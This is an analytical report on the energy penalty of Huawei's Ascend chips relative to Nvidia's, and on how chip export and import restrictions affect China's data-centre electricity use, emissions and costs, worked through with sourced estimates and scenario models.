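Epoch AI thinks its cooling-based estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, though product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Cottier and Bye's 90% range for computing power at Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If power is held at 170 MW, that range would give a penalty of 1.4 to 5.5.

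That range exaggerates the uncertainty about efficiency, though. When Epoch AI doesn't know how many chips a site has, it usually divides the site's power by an assumed power per chip. It seems to have done this at Horinger, because its figures for every building there work out to 2.0 to 2.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If the cooling estimate is 30% too high, the estimated number of chips is also 30% too high, and the power per chip hardly changes.

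The ratio is therefore calculated mostly from the 910C's specifications, and only the size of the site comes from the images. The key assumption is the power per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which works out at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. For servers from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI generally multiplies the chip's power by 1.74, a factor it took from the GB200 NVL72. This factor may be too low for Huawei's systems because they have many optical links.

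Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a second Chinese site, which also uses the 910C, has 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 MW. That is 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 2.1 times as much as Colossus 2.

Including cooling in the comparison might put the penalty slightly below 2.5. Colossus 2 cools its equipment with air, which usually takes more electricity than evaporative towers like Horinger's.

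### Electricity per token

Companies that serve models to users care most about electricity per token. Other outlets give two versions of a *Financial Times* figure for this. According to Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry*, experts say current Chinese chips need 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same number of tokens. Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity to cover up the power efficiency* describes the chips as 30% to 50% "less power efficient".

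These are different claims. If a chip needs 30% to 50% more electricity per token, the penalty is 1.3 to 1.5, and its output per watt is 23% to 33% lower. If its output per watt is 30% to 50% lower, the penalty is 1/0.7 to 1/0.5, or 1.4 to 2.0. Harici's version is more likely to be right because it gives a measurable quantity, while "less power efficient" could be shorthand for either.

A penalty of 1.3 to 1.5 times also fits the chips' specifications. The H20 reads 2.2 times as much data from memory per joule as the 910C, but the 910C does 2.9 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per joule. If somewhat under 60% of the H20's electricity went to memory-bound decode and the rest to compute-bound prefill, the 910C would need about 40% more electricity for the same work. This is only a plausibility check, since neither outlet says which Chinese chips or workloads the experts meant.

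The H20 is also a weak standard for efficiency because it belongs to Nvidia's older Hopper generation. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that a rack of GB300s delivers up to 15 times as much throughput per megawatt as Hopper chips on one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is the manufacturer's best case, but it means that a chip slightly less efficient than the H20 can still be far less efficient than the best chips.

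In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia B200s for SemiAnalysis, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. When the model came out, the chips produced 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt. Six weeks later, better software alone had raised this to nearly 500,000, or about 1.8 million tokens per kilowatt-hour (500,000 × 3,600 / 1,000). These figures assume 2.17 kilowatts per chip, which is the power a data centre has to set aside, including cooling. The chips may draw less in practice.

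For Huawei, the closest comparable figure is a modelled estimate. In a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) tested this ratio by modelling how fast each system could run DeepSeek's models. It estimated that one Nvidia B300 can do the inference work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips. The comparison favoured Nvidia because the Nvidia figures came from a benchmark with shorter prompts and well-tuned software.

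Cunningham also calculates that 16,000 chips in CloudMatrix systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The SpaceX filing implies 2.0 kilowatts for each GB300 processor. Three to five Ascends would therefore use 2.2 to 3.6 times as much electricity as the single B300 they replace.

For training, Cunningham's estimate is much worse for Huawei. It puts the B300's delivered speed at eight to ten times that of a 910C. With the same power figures, this means the 910C uses 5.8 to 7.2 times as much energy for the same work. By specification, a B200 has only about three times the 16-bit speed of a 910C. The rest of the gap can come from shorter number formats, which the 910C supports less well, and from the time that large Ascend clusters lose to communication delays and failures. Few outsiders can check the estimate or these explanations, because Chinese developers rarely publish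 how long a training run took or how much of that time went to restarts. Meituan, a delivery company that trained a large model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, did not disclose either figure.

### What Rubin changes

The 5.4-fold gain in performance per megawatt from Blackwell to Rubin, its successor, comes from SemiAnalysis, which compared the cloud company CoreWeave's tests of a pre-production Rubin rack with its own measurements of Blackwell. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) shows that the gain depends heavily on how fast each user receives text. Providers can deliver faster answers by serving fewer users at a time, but this uses more electricity per answer.

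| Tokens per second for each user | Rubin's gain over the GB300, July 2026 | Rubin's gain over the GB200 with 2025 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | about 2 times | under 3 times at low speeds |
| 150 | between 2 and 4 times | about 10 times |
| 200 | about 4 times | about 6 times |
| 300 | 5.4 times | the GB200 cannot reach this speed |

The figure of 5.4 applies only at one extreme speed, which the GB300 can barely reach. Nvidia's advertised tenfold gain compares Rubin with the older chip running year-old software. At ordinary speeds Rubin is about twice as efficient, which is roughly the gain expected from the hardware, since Rubin doubles the speed of 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic and has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the B300.

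Nvidia reports larger gains for AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens of earlier text. In August 2026, Koparkar reported that Rubin outperformed the GB300 by up to 30 times per megawatt on recorded coding sessions, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. In November, Nvidia submitted results to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports more than ten times the throughput per watt for agents, but at most double in training.

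If a Chinese company stays with the 910C while American firms switch to Rubin, its energy penalty in peak arithmetic would rise from a factor of 2.5 to at most about 5. For ordinary text generation, the penalty would rise from between 2.2 and 3.6 to roughly 4 to 7. The gap may be much larger for agents, which account for a growing share of the work. SemiAnalysis also expects Rubin's lead to grow as its software matures.

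### Horinger's next building

Taken literally, Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that Huawei's new chips would need over 70% more electricity than its old ones for the same work. A sixth building, due in early 2028, is supposed to use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. It would add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 today.

Most of this decline comes from how the unit is defined. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, integer or floating-point, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 910C scores 0.76 because it can perform about 1,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. The 950DT, the version that Epoch AI expects in the new building, really is slower with 8-bit integers. It reaches only about 1,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, partly because its dies are smaller.

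But developers seldom train large models with 8-bit integers. According to Epoch AI, most leading training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C does not support, so it has to use 16-bit numbers at half the speed. For inference, the 950DT can use 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI lists it at 2,000 trillion operations per second in that format. The next table uses the shortest format that each chip supports for each task, and the power per chip that Epoch AI's figures imply (1.5 kilowatts for the 910C and 1.8 for the 950DT).

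| Per kilowatt of IT power | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Training, trillion operations per second | 500 (16-bit) | 560 (8-bit) |
| Inference, trillion operations per second | 1,000 (8-bit) | 1,130 (4-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The new chip is slightly better on every measure except the H100-equivalent. It should gain more in text generation than the bandwidth figure suggests, because 4-bit weights use half the memory of 8-bit ones.

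The power figure for the new building is also uncertain. The building was still unfinished in August 2026, and 1.8 kilowatts is about what Epoch AI's standard factor of 1.74 gives for a chip that draws 1 kilowatt. If the 950DT draws less than 1 kilowatt, it will look more energy-efficient.

Cunningham is far more optimistic about the 950DT than Epoch AI's unit would suggest. In the same model of DeepSeek's workload, the chip uses about as much electricity per token as the GB300 and a third as much as the 910C. The comparison with the GB300 is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 generates text about three times as fast as a 950DT, so the two could use the same electricity per token only if the 950DT drew a third of the power. By Epoch AI's figures, it draws over three-quarters as much (1.8 kilowatts against 2.3), so it would use 2.3 to 2.6 times as much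 electricity per token. Huawei's chips are probably becoming more efficient, even if the 950DT doesn't match the GB300.

### One site, several penalties

Horinger's penalty of 2.5 can become 1.4 or 4.9 without any change to the hardware.

Comparing the site with H100s instead of Blackwell chips gives the low figure. The H100 server that Newkirk and colleagues studied has eight chips and is rated at 10.2 kilowatts. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for other equipment gives about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. Horinger needs 2.1 kilowatts, or 1.4 times as much, to match the peak output of one H100. This comparison is relevant for a company whose realistic alternative is an older Nvidia chip.

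The high figure applies to models that work well with 4-bit numbers, which double the speed of Blackwell chips but do not speed up the 910C.

Chips may also differ in how much of their peak performance they reach in practice. The 910C's peak is 76% of the H100's, but DeepSeek put its performance at 60% of the H100's. That figure was for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. If Blackwell chips reach the same share of their peak as the H100, using DeepSeek's figure raises Horinger's penalty from 2.5 to 3.1.

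Huawei's engineers, by contrast, claim that the CloudMatrix generates 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of peak speed, more than Nvidia chips running a popular open-source program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. Even if that is right, the figure measures how well the software uses the chip. To match the NVL72 in electricity per token, the CloudMatrix would have to produce 2.5 times as many tokens as the NVL72 from the same peak speed.

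The H100-equivalent can be a very poor measure of how well a chip handles inference. For example, the H20 should reach about 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as only 0.15 of an H100, although it can generate text faster than one. By Epoch AI's method, a data centre full of H20s would need over 4.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, more than twice Horinger's figure. Yet the experts in the *Financial Times* report rate the H20 as the more efficient chip for producing tokens.

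## Do the restrictions raise or lower total electricity use and emissions?

The restrictions make each AI task in China use more electricity, but they also limit how many tasks Chinese companies can run. On balance, China's data centres probably use less electricity at present than they would with free access to Nvidia's chips. The worldwide total changes much less, because chips that China doesn't get mostly go to other buyers. These conclusions rest on simple calculations, since none of the main scenario studies isolates the effect of export controls or import restrictions.

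### What the scenario models can and cannot represent

The closest model comes from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies and advises energy projects. Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, in *Feeding the Machine*, built a system dynamics model, a simulation in which quantities such as computing capacity build up over time and influence each other through feedback loops. It runs from 1980 to 2060. When demand for computing exceeds supply, companies want more data centres, but they can build only part of what they want:

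fraction built = min(available power / power required, available chips / chips demanded)

The scarcer input decides. If there is power for 80% of the planned data centres but chips for only half, companies build half.

The researchers then modelled two changes that each halve a chip's efficiency, measured in operations per joule. When each chip drew twice as much power, the electricity use of AI data centres rose in proportion. When each chip did half as much arithmetic, electricity use fell drastically. A likely reason is that slower chips make computing scarcer and more expensive, which slows the growth of the whole market.

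Huawei's Ascend 910C is more like the slower chip than the higher-power one, with a third of the speed of Nvidia's B200 and 70% of its power rating. But the model gives all regions the same supply of chips, so it can't represent a region that falls behind in efficiency because of poor access to chips. Özgün and colleagues acknowledge this and name the US–China restrictions as a subject for later versions.

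Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates markets for energy and land and the resulting emissions. They calculate the electricity use of AI as

E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

where S is the number of operations that users demand in year t and γ is the electricity per operation, including cooling and networking. They ran the model only for the United States. With γ fixed, AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10% of American electricity. Efficiency matters a great deal. If computing performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity use falls to a level that the researchers themselves call implausibly low.

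Prices matter much less in this model. When Kim and colleagues varied the price elasticity (the percentage by which demand changes when the price rises by 1%) from −0.2 to −1.2, electricity use changed by no more than 5%. By contrast, raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%. An export control could enter the model as a higher γ. Since demand hardly responds to price, an energy penalty of 2.5 would then raise electricity use almost 2.5-fold. However, the model doesn't limit the supply of chips, so it can represent the loss of efficiency but not the shortage.

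The International Energy Agency (IEA) instead calculates electricity use from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, so fewer chips directly lower its estimates. In 2025, its *Energy demand from AI* projected that electricity use by data centres worldwide would rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. In its Headwinds Case, slow adoption and tight supply chains hold consumption at around 700 TWh in 2035, about 500 TWh below the central projection for that year.

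The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) keeps these cases and adds that trade restrictions could push outcomes towards Headwinds, but it does not model the restrictions separately. The 500 TWh also reflects disappointing revenues from AI, high interest rates and delays in connecting data centres to the grid, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of trade policy alone. Headwinds also doesn't include any extra electricity use from less efficient equipment, because it assumes that equipment keeps getting more efficient.

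Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, has published four scenarios from its system dynamics model. *The triangle that explains AI’s energy problem* (2025) puts electricity demand in 2030 under "Limits to Growth" at a quarter of that under "Abundance Without Boundaries". The limits are slow permits and grid connections, regulatory caps, and shortages of transformers and workers. They don't include trade, but a shortage of chips would have a similar effect. Schneider Electric warns that lower electricity use is not necessarily a sign of sustainable development. The same caution applies to export controls, which can reduce electricity use simply by leaving people with less computing.

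*Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, by Fan, Wilson and colleagues at Oxford and the Austrian institute IIASA, has the longest-range projections. The pathways are five scenarios for the world's development that climate researchers use as a common framework. One of them, "Regional Rivalry", describes a fragmented world of resurgent nationalism. The researchers measured how data-centre electricity use had changed with a United Nations index of digital development. From 2010 to 2017, efficiency gains were so strong that electricity use fell 0.5% for each 1% rise in the index. From 2020 onwards, it rose 7.5% for each 1% rise. The researchers used these two relationships to set the lower and upper bounds of their projections.

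By 2050, data centres use between 1,800 and 5,000 TWh, depending on the pathway. Regional Rivalry gives the lowest figure because incomes and digital services grow more slowly, not because chips are worse. All five pathways start from the IEA's estimate for 2030, so the comparison excludes the effects of today's controls before that date. For North America and Europe, Fan and colleagues find that uncertainty about efficiency and demand within the industry matters more than the choice of pathway. Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) includes a comparable scenario, Archipelagos, in which worries about trade and border security hamper technology.

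| Model or scenario | What fragmentation would act on | Effect on electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Özgün and colleagues | Chip quality and supply | Up if chips draw more power, down if they are slower or scarcer |
| Kim and colleagues | Electricity per operation | Up |
| IEA, Headwinds | Investment and adoption | Down |
| Schneider Electric, Limits to Growth | Infrastructure and permits | Down |
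| Fan and colleagues, Regional Rivalry | Economic growth and digitalisation | Down |

Most of the models that show the restrictions lowering electricity use or emissions leave out the energy penalty, and the one that shows an increase leaves out the chip shortage. Determining which effect is larger in China requires accounting for both.

### The same compute on Huawei's chips

Suppose that Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents of AI compute in 2026, and that Chinese companies would have bought the same amount from Nvidia without the restrictions. Each H100-equivalent needs 2.1 kilowatts of IT power at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus, and 0.85 kilowatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

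- Huawei: 880,000 × 2.1 kilowatts = 1.85 gigawatts
- Nvidia: 880,000 × 0.85 kilowatts = 0.75 gigawatts
- Difference: 1.1 gigawatts

If the equipment runs all year and draws 70% of that power on average, the difference is 1.1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.7, or about 7 TWh a year. China generated about 10,600 TWh in 2025, so the extra electricity used by a year's worth of Huawei chips equals less than 0.1% of the country's generation.

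The result depends on several assumptions, and the next table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Extra electricity, TWh a year |
|---|---|
| As above | 6.7 |
| Cooling and power losses add 20% at both kinds of site | 8.1 |
| The alternative is Nvidia's Rubin, at twice Blackwell's efficiency | 9.0 |
| The alternative is the H100 or H200, at 1.45 kilowatts | 3.5 |
| Chinese output equals only 250,000 H200s | 1.9 |

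The last row uses the output implied by the Institute for Progress's estimate for all Chinese chipmakers. That output is less than a third of the 880,000 assumed for Huawei alone. Part of the gap may come from the use of H100-equivalents, which overstate the 910C's usefulness for training. Uncertainty about how many chips China can make affects the answer more than uncertainty about their efficiency.

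Chips run for several years, so the extra electricity use accumulates. After five years of such output, it would reach about 34 TWh a year. The IEA projects that Chinese data centres will use 175 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. If all of that growth came from chips as inefficient as those at Horinger, about 60% of it, or 104 TWh, would be due to their inefficiency. This upper limit equals 1% of China's generation in 2025. The true figure must be well below it, since the projection also covers ordinary servers and imported chips.

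### When chips are scarce

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that China would have the same amount of compute with or without the restrictions. Huawei can't make as many chips as Chinese companies want, so a company that can't get an Nvidia chip often gets no substitute.

Let r be the replacement rate, the amount of extra domestic compute that appears for each unit of imported compute that restrictions keep out. For each H100-equivalent of Blackwell chips that China loses, its need for IT power changes by

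2.1 × r − 0.85 kilowatts

The two terms cancel when r = 0.85 / 2.1 = 0.40, which is 1 divided by the energy penalty. Restrictions therefore raise China's electricity use only if domestic chips replace more than 40% of the lost compute. If the lost chips are H200s, which need about 1.45 kilowatts each, the break-even rises to 69%.

| Share of lost compute replaced | Change if China loses a million H100-equivalents of Blackwell chips, TWh a year | Change if it loses a million H200s, TWh a year |
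|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5.2 | −8.9 |
| 20% | −2.6 | −6.3 |
| 40% | about 0 | −3.7 |
| 70% | +3.8 | about 0 |
| 100% | +7.7 | +4.0 |

In the short run, the replacement rate is probably close to zero. Huawei already makes about as many chips as its supplies allow and could sell nearly all of them even if Nvidia's chips were freely available, so blocking H200s adds little to its output. If Chinese companies had installed all of the two million H200s they reportedly ordered, the chips would have needed 2.9 gigawatts of IT power and used about 18 TWh a year, well over twice the 7 TWh penalty. Orders can exaggerate what buyers would install, but even half that number of chips would outweigh the penalty.

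Huawei's entire annual output of AI chips would use as much electricity as about 2.2 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia compute. SpaceXAI has half that amount at Colossus 2 alone, so without the restrictions, China's internet companies and AI developers together would plausibly have bought more than 2.2 million H100-equivalents a year.

The replacement rate could rise. Beijing's import restrictions give domestic makers a guaranteed market, and the revenue can pay for new factories. If Chinese manufacturers eventually supply most of the compute China would otherwise have imported, and their chips are still far less efficient, the restrictions will start to raise China's electricity use. That seems some way off, since Del Sozzo and colleagues expect Chinese production capacity to fall further behind Nvidia's through 2027.

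The fall in China's own consumption also overstates how much electricity Chinese users save. A company that can't import Blackwell chips may rent them in Malaysia, which uses as much electricity as running them at home but draws it from Malaysia's grid. The IEA expects data centres in Southeast Asia to more than double their electricity use by 2030, partly because of the hub in Singapore and southern Malaysia, though it does not estimate how much of this serves Chinese customers. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access should reduce this shift. Companies may also keep running old chips that they would otherwise have retired, which adds to consumption in China.

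### Where the unsold chips go

The effect on global electricity use and emissions depends mainly on whether a chip that China doesn't receive goes to someone else or never gets made. The Institute for Progress raised this issue about the H200, because making a chip for China may use manufacturing capacity that could have served American customers. Washington's licensing rule for the H200 reflects the same concern.

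In 2026 the unsold chips, or their parts, very likely go to other buyers. The IEA reports that high-bandwidth memory now limits production of AI servers. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'. A new memory factory takes about two years to start production, so the shortage could last at least until late 2027. Until then, there is enough memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year.

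When memory limits chip production, the effect on electricity use depends on what Nvidia makes with that memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a B300 has 288, so the memory for a million H200s would be enough for about 490,000 B300s. Those B300s would need almost as many large logic dies as the H200s, since a B300 contains two and an H200 one. They would need 1.1 gigawatts of IT power instead of 1.45, and would do about 11% more arithmetic if a B300 is as fast as a B200 on 16-bit numbers. Keeping a million H200s out of China could therefore slightly lower the world's electricity use, provided that Nvidia uses the freed capacity for newer chips.

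Power shortages may reduce the effect further. In many places a new data centre has to wait five to ten years for a grid connection, according to the IEA. In terms of the DNV formula, chips are the scarcer input in China, while power is often the scarcer one in the United States. An American company that has used up its grid connection can install the chips that China didn't get only by replacing older ones, which lets it do more work with the same electricity.

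If the rest of the world uses about as much electricity as before, restrictions raise the global total only through the extra chips that Chinese makers produce because of them. If none of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would exist without the restrictions, they add 1.85 gigawatts, or about 11 TWh a year, to the world's consumption. This is 2.3% of the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates for all data centres in 2025. If Huawei would have made and sold the same chips anyway, the addition is zero. For 2026 the addition is probably closer to zero, because Huawei had a home market and government support before Beijing began turning Nvidia's chips away.

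This argument depends on the shortage of memory and manufacturing capacity. If both become plentiful while demand outside China weakens, Nvidia will make fewer chips when it loses Chinese customers. Restrictions would then reduce global electricity use as well as China's.

### The rebound effect

A rebound effect occurs when better efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. If use grows so much that total consumption rises, economists call it the Jevons paradox. According to the IEA, AI shows signs of this. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Lower costs explain only part of this growth, because AI models also became more capable and people began to use them for videos, long chains of reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds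 or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

Export controls could cause a rebound in reverse. Inefficient chips make computing more expensive, so Chinese companies should use less of it, and this would offset part of the energy penalty. The size of the offset depends on how much the cost rises and how strongly demand responds:

change in electricity use = p × k^ε

Here p is the energy penalty, k is the factor by which the cost of computing rises, and ε is the price elasticity of demand.

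Higher electricity use alone adds little to the cost of computing. The IEA puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and 70% load, five years of electricity costs about $2,450 per kilowatt, or roughly 5% of the total. Using 2.5 times as much electricity for the same computing therefore raises its cost by only 7.5%. With Kim and colleagues' central estimate of −0.7 for the elasticity of demand, demand falls by 5%, but electricity use rises by a factor of 2.4.

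Higher chip prices could reduce demand much more. To cancel a 2.5-fold efficiency penalty, the total cost of computing would have to rise 3.7-fold at an elasticity of −0.7, or 2.1-fold at −1.2. These elasticities come from studies of internet services and other digital products, so they are a weak guide to how companies that train large models would respond. Price also may not be what limits Chinese buyers. If they can't get more chips at any price they are willing to pay, chip supply determines how much computing they can do, and the price elasticity hardly matters.

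López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, compared the rebound with the savings from better chips. They measured the power use of servers training an image-recognition model on five generations of Nvidia graphics cards and calculated one server's emissions over six years. With a fixed, heavy workload on Poland's coal-heavy grid, upgrading the card saved up to 1.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Keeping each new card busy 90% of the time instead raised emissions by 8.9 tonnes compared with the fixed workload.

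This was a scenario, not an observation of what users do, and a single workstation is very different from a large data centre. Still, companies that spend tens of thousands of dollars per kilowatt have a strong reason to keep their chips running. A Chinese company that can't upgrade misses the energy saving, but it also has no new capacity to fill.

### Carbon intensity

The emissions from a kilowatt-hour depend on the power plants that generate it. China's grid emits about 550 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and the American grid about 380. The extra 7 TWh in the counterfactual would then cause about 3.7 million tonnes of emissions a year. By comparison, the IEA expects data centres worldwide to cause about 350 million tonnes in 2035.

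The average carbon intensity of electricity is almost a third lower in the United States than in China, but moving chips from China to the United States probably wouldn't cut emissions by that much, because American data centres tend to be in places with dirtier electricity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) calculates that about 90% of the electricity demand of the country's largest data centres is in grid areas with a carbon intensity above the national average. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that the electricity used by American data centres is about 50% more carbon-intensive than the grid average. That would be about 570 grams per kilowatt-hour, slightly more than China's average.

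These figures are based on the electricity on the local grid and exclude contracts for renewable power. Technology companies have signed contracts for renewable electricity equal to almost half of all data-centre consumption, according to the IEA. Some of these contracts pay for wind and solar farms that would not otherwise exist, so the grid figures may overstate the companies' emissions. But developers that can't get a grid connection are turning to their own gas-fired generators. The IEA estimates that data centres could have 15 to 27 gigawatts of these by 2030, mostly in the United States.

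Averages can also mislead in China, because emissions depend on which plants produce more when a data centre opens. Inner Mongolia, where Horinger is located, has both large coal plants and large wind farms. If new wind and solar power covered most of the additional demand and the intensity was 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, the 7 TWh would cause 0.7 million tonnes of emissions. Fan and colleagues calculate that data centres worldwide would have to get below this intensity from 2030 to stay within a 1% share of the carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming.

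### Manufacturing emissions and older chips

Using weaker chips also increases manufacturing emissions, because it takes more of them to provide the same computing power. Matching one H100 takes about 1.3 Ascend 910Cs, compared with 0.4 of the Blackwell chips in Colossus 2.

López-Rauhut and colleagues' figures imply that making one workstation graphics card causes 230 to 250 kilograms of emissions. Data-centre chips have larger dies and stacked memory, so their manufacturing emissions are assumed to be five times as high, or 1.25 tonnes each. Making the additional chips then causes a little over 1.1 tonnes of emissions per H100-equivalent. Running them takes 1.25 kilowatts more than running Blackwell chips, which at 70% load and 550 grams per kilowatt-hour adds 4.2 tonnes a year, or 21 tonnes over five years. Manufacturing thus adds only about 5% to the emissions from the extra electricity.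 On a very clean grid, with 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, manufacturing and the extra electricity would cause about equal emissions.

This estimate probably understates the emissions from making Huawei's chips. SMIC has to discard more dies than TSMC, and making a die that fails its tests causes as many emissions as making one that works. But even if making each Huawei chip caused three times the assumed emissions, running it would still account for most of its total emissions on China's present grid.

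Keeping old chips for longer avoids the emissions from making new ones. Whether this lowers total emissions depends on how heavily the chips are used and how clean the electricity is. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that, in Germany, replacing the graphics card once in six years reduced a heavily used server's total emissions by 13%. For a lightly used server, one replacement made no difference and two raised emissions by 10%. In Sweden, where electricity causes few emissions, manufacturing caused most of the total.

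China's large AI data centres are closer to the heavily used server. An Nvidia A100 from 2020, rated at 400 watts and running at 70% load, causes about 1.35 tonnes of emissions a year on China's grid, not counting the rest of the server. A B200 would do the same work with 14% of its capacity and cause about 0.47 tonnes. The same share of its manufacturing emissions is about 0.17 tonnes, which the switch would offset in roughly ten weeks. By making Chinese companies keep using A100s, the restrictions raise the emissions from the work those chips do. If another customer buys the B200 instead, the restrictions don't avoid its manufacturing emissions.

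## What other resources are wasted, and who pays?

Extra electricity is one of the smaller costs of the restrictions. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's Horinger campus took about 2.5 times as much investment as Colossus 2 for the same peak computing performance, and the extra investment is more than twenty times the cost of the extra electricity. China has also lost money on idle data centres, defective chips and duplicated engineering, though the restrictions caused only part of that. American chipmakers have taken charges of more than $5 billion on chips they designed for China.

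### Costs and transfers

A subsidy is a transfer, which moves money between people without using up electricity, silicon wafers, engineers' time or anything else that could have served another purpose. When a province pays half of a data centre's power bill, the data centre uses as much electricity as before, and taxpayers or other electricity customers cover that half. Adding the subsidy to the full price of the electricity would count that half twice.

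Profit is also largely a transfer. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct product costs, was 72.4% in the quarter it reported in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Some of that pays for research, but much of it goes to shareholders. A Chinese company that buys from Nvidia sends this money abroad, while Huawei's profit stays in China. Domestic chips can therefore be a bad deal for the company that buys them but less bad for the country.

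### Electricity discounts

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres running on Chinese chips. Data centres with foreign chips do not qualify. Harici puts the discounted price at about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, compared with an American industrial average of 9.1 cents. Some provinces reportedly also give cash grants that cover about a year of a data centre's operating costs.

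The evidence for this is thin. Reuters' *China Offers Tech Giants Cheap Power to Boost Domestic AI Chips* (2025) and Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) both cite the *Financial Times* for the discounts, and it did not name its sources. The provinces do not seem to have published the terms, so it is unclear how many data centres get the discount or for how long. The figures are also hard to reconcile. A price of 0.4 yuan after a 50% cut implies 0.8 yuan before it, a high price for provinces that attract data centres with cheap power. Perhaps only a few sites get the full 50%.

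Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* overstates the effect of Beijing's ban on Nvidia chips when it says the ban immediately raised the power use of AI data centres by 30% to 50%. That range is how much more electricity Chinese chips use per token than Nvidia's H20. Total power use would rise by the same share only if companies replaced all their Nvidia chips at once and kept producing the same number of tokens.

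Little information about the discounts has emerged since. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* treated them as established and argued that they also help fill underused data centres, but it gave no figures for what the provinces had paid. National policy has moved in the same direction. In June 2026, the government included AI's power demand in its energy strategy for the first time, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026). That month, Udinmwen (2026), in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*, described a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would use mostly domestic chips.

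The real cost to China of the discounted electricity may be lower than its price. The Strategist reports that western regions sometimes discard over 30% of their potential wind and solar output. A data centre that uses this surplus takes power from nobody else. But AI data centres run day and night, so when there is no surplus they need electricity that someone else could have used.

### What the same computing power costs

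Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, at $6.4 billion and of Colossus 2, with 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, at $35.8 billion. The table spreads these costs over five years. It assumes that both sites pay 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour and draw 70% of their IT power on average, and leaves out cooling.

| Per H100-equivalent | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
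| Capital | $79,000 | $32,000 |
| Capital per year | $15,800 | $6,400 |
| Electricity per year | $650 | $260 |
| Total per year | $16,450 | $6,700 |

Horinger's electricity costs about $650 a year (2.1 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.7 × $0.05), or 4% of the yearly total. Even free electricity would offset only about 7% of Horinger's cost disadvantage of $9,750 a year.

Epoch AI seems to have estimated the capital costs by multiplying its power estimates by a standard cost, since both sites come to about $38,000 per kilowatt of IT power. If so, the ratio of 2.5 just reflects the energy penalty and isn't independent evidence. Horinger may well have been cheaper to build. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) says that China builds data centres at unit costs the West cannot match. But even if Horinger had cost half as much, electricity would make up only 8% of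 the total.

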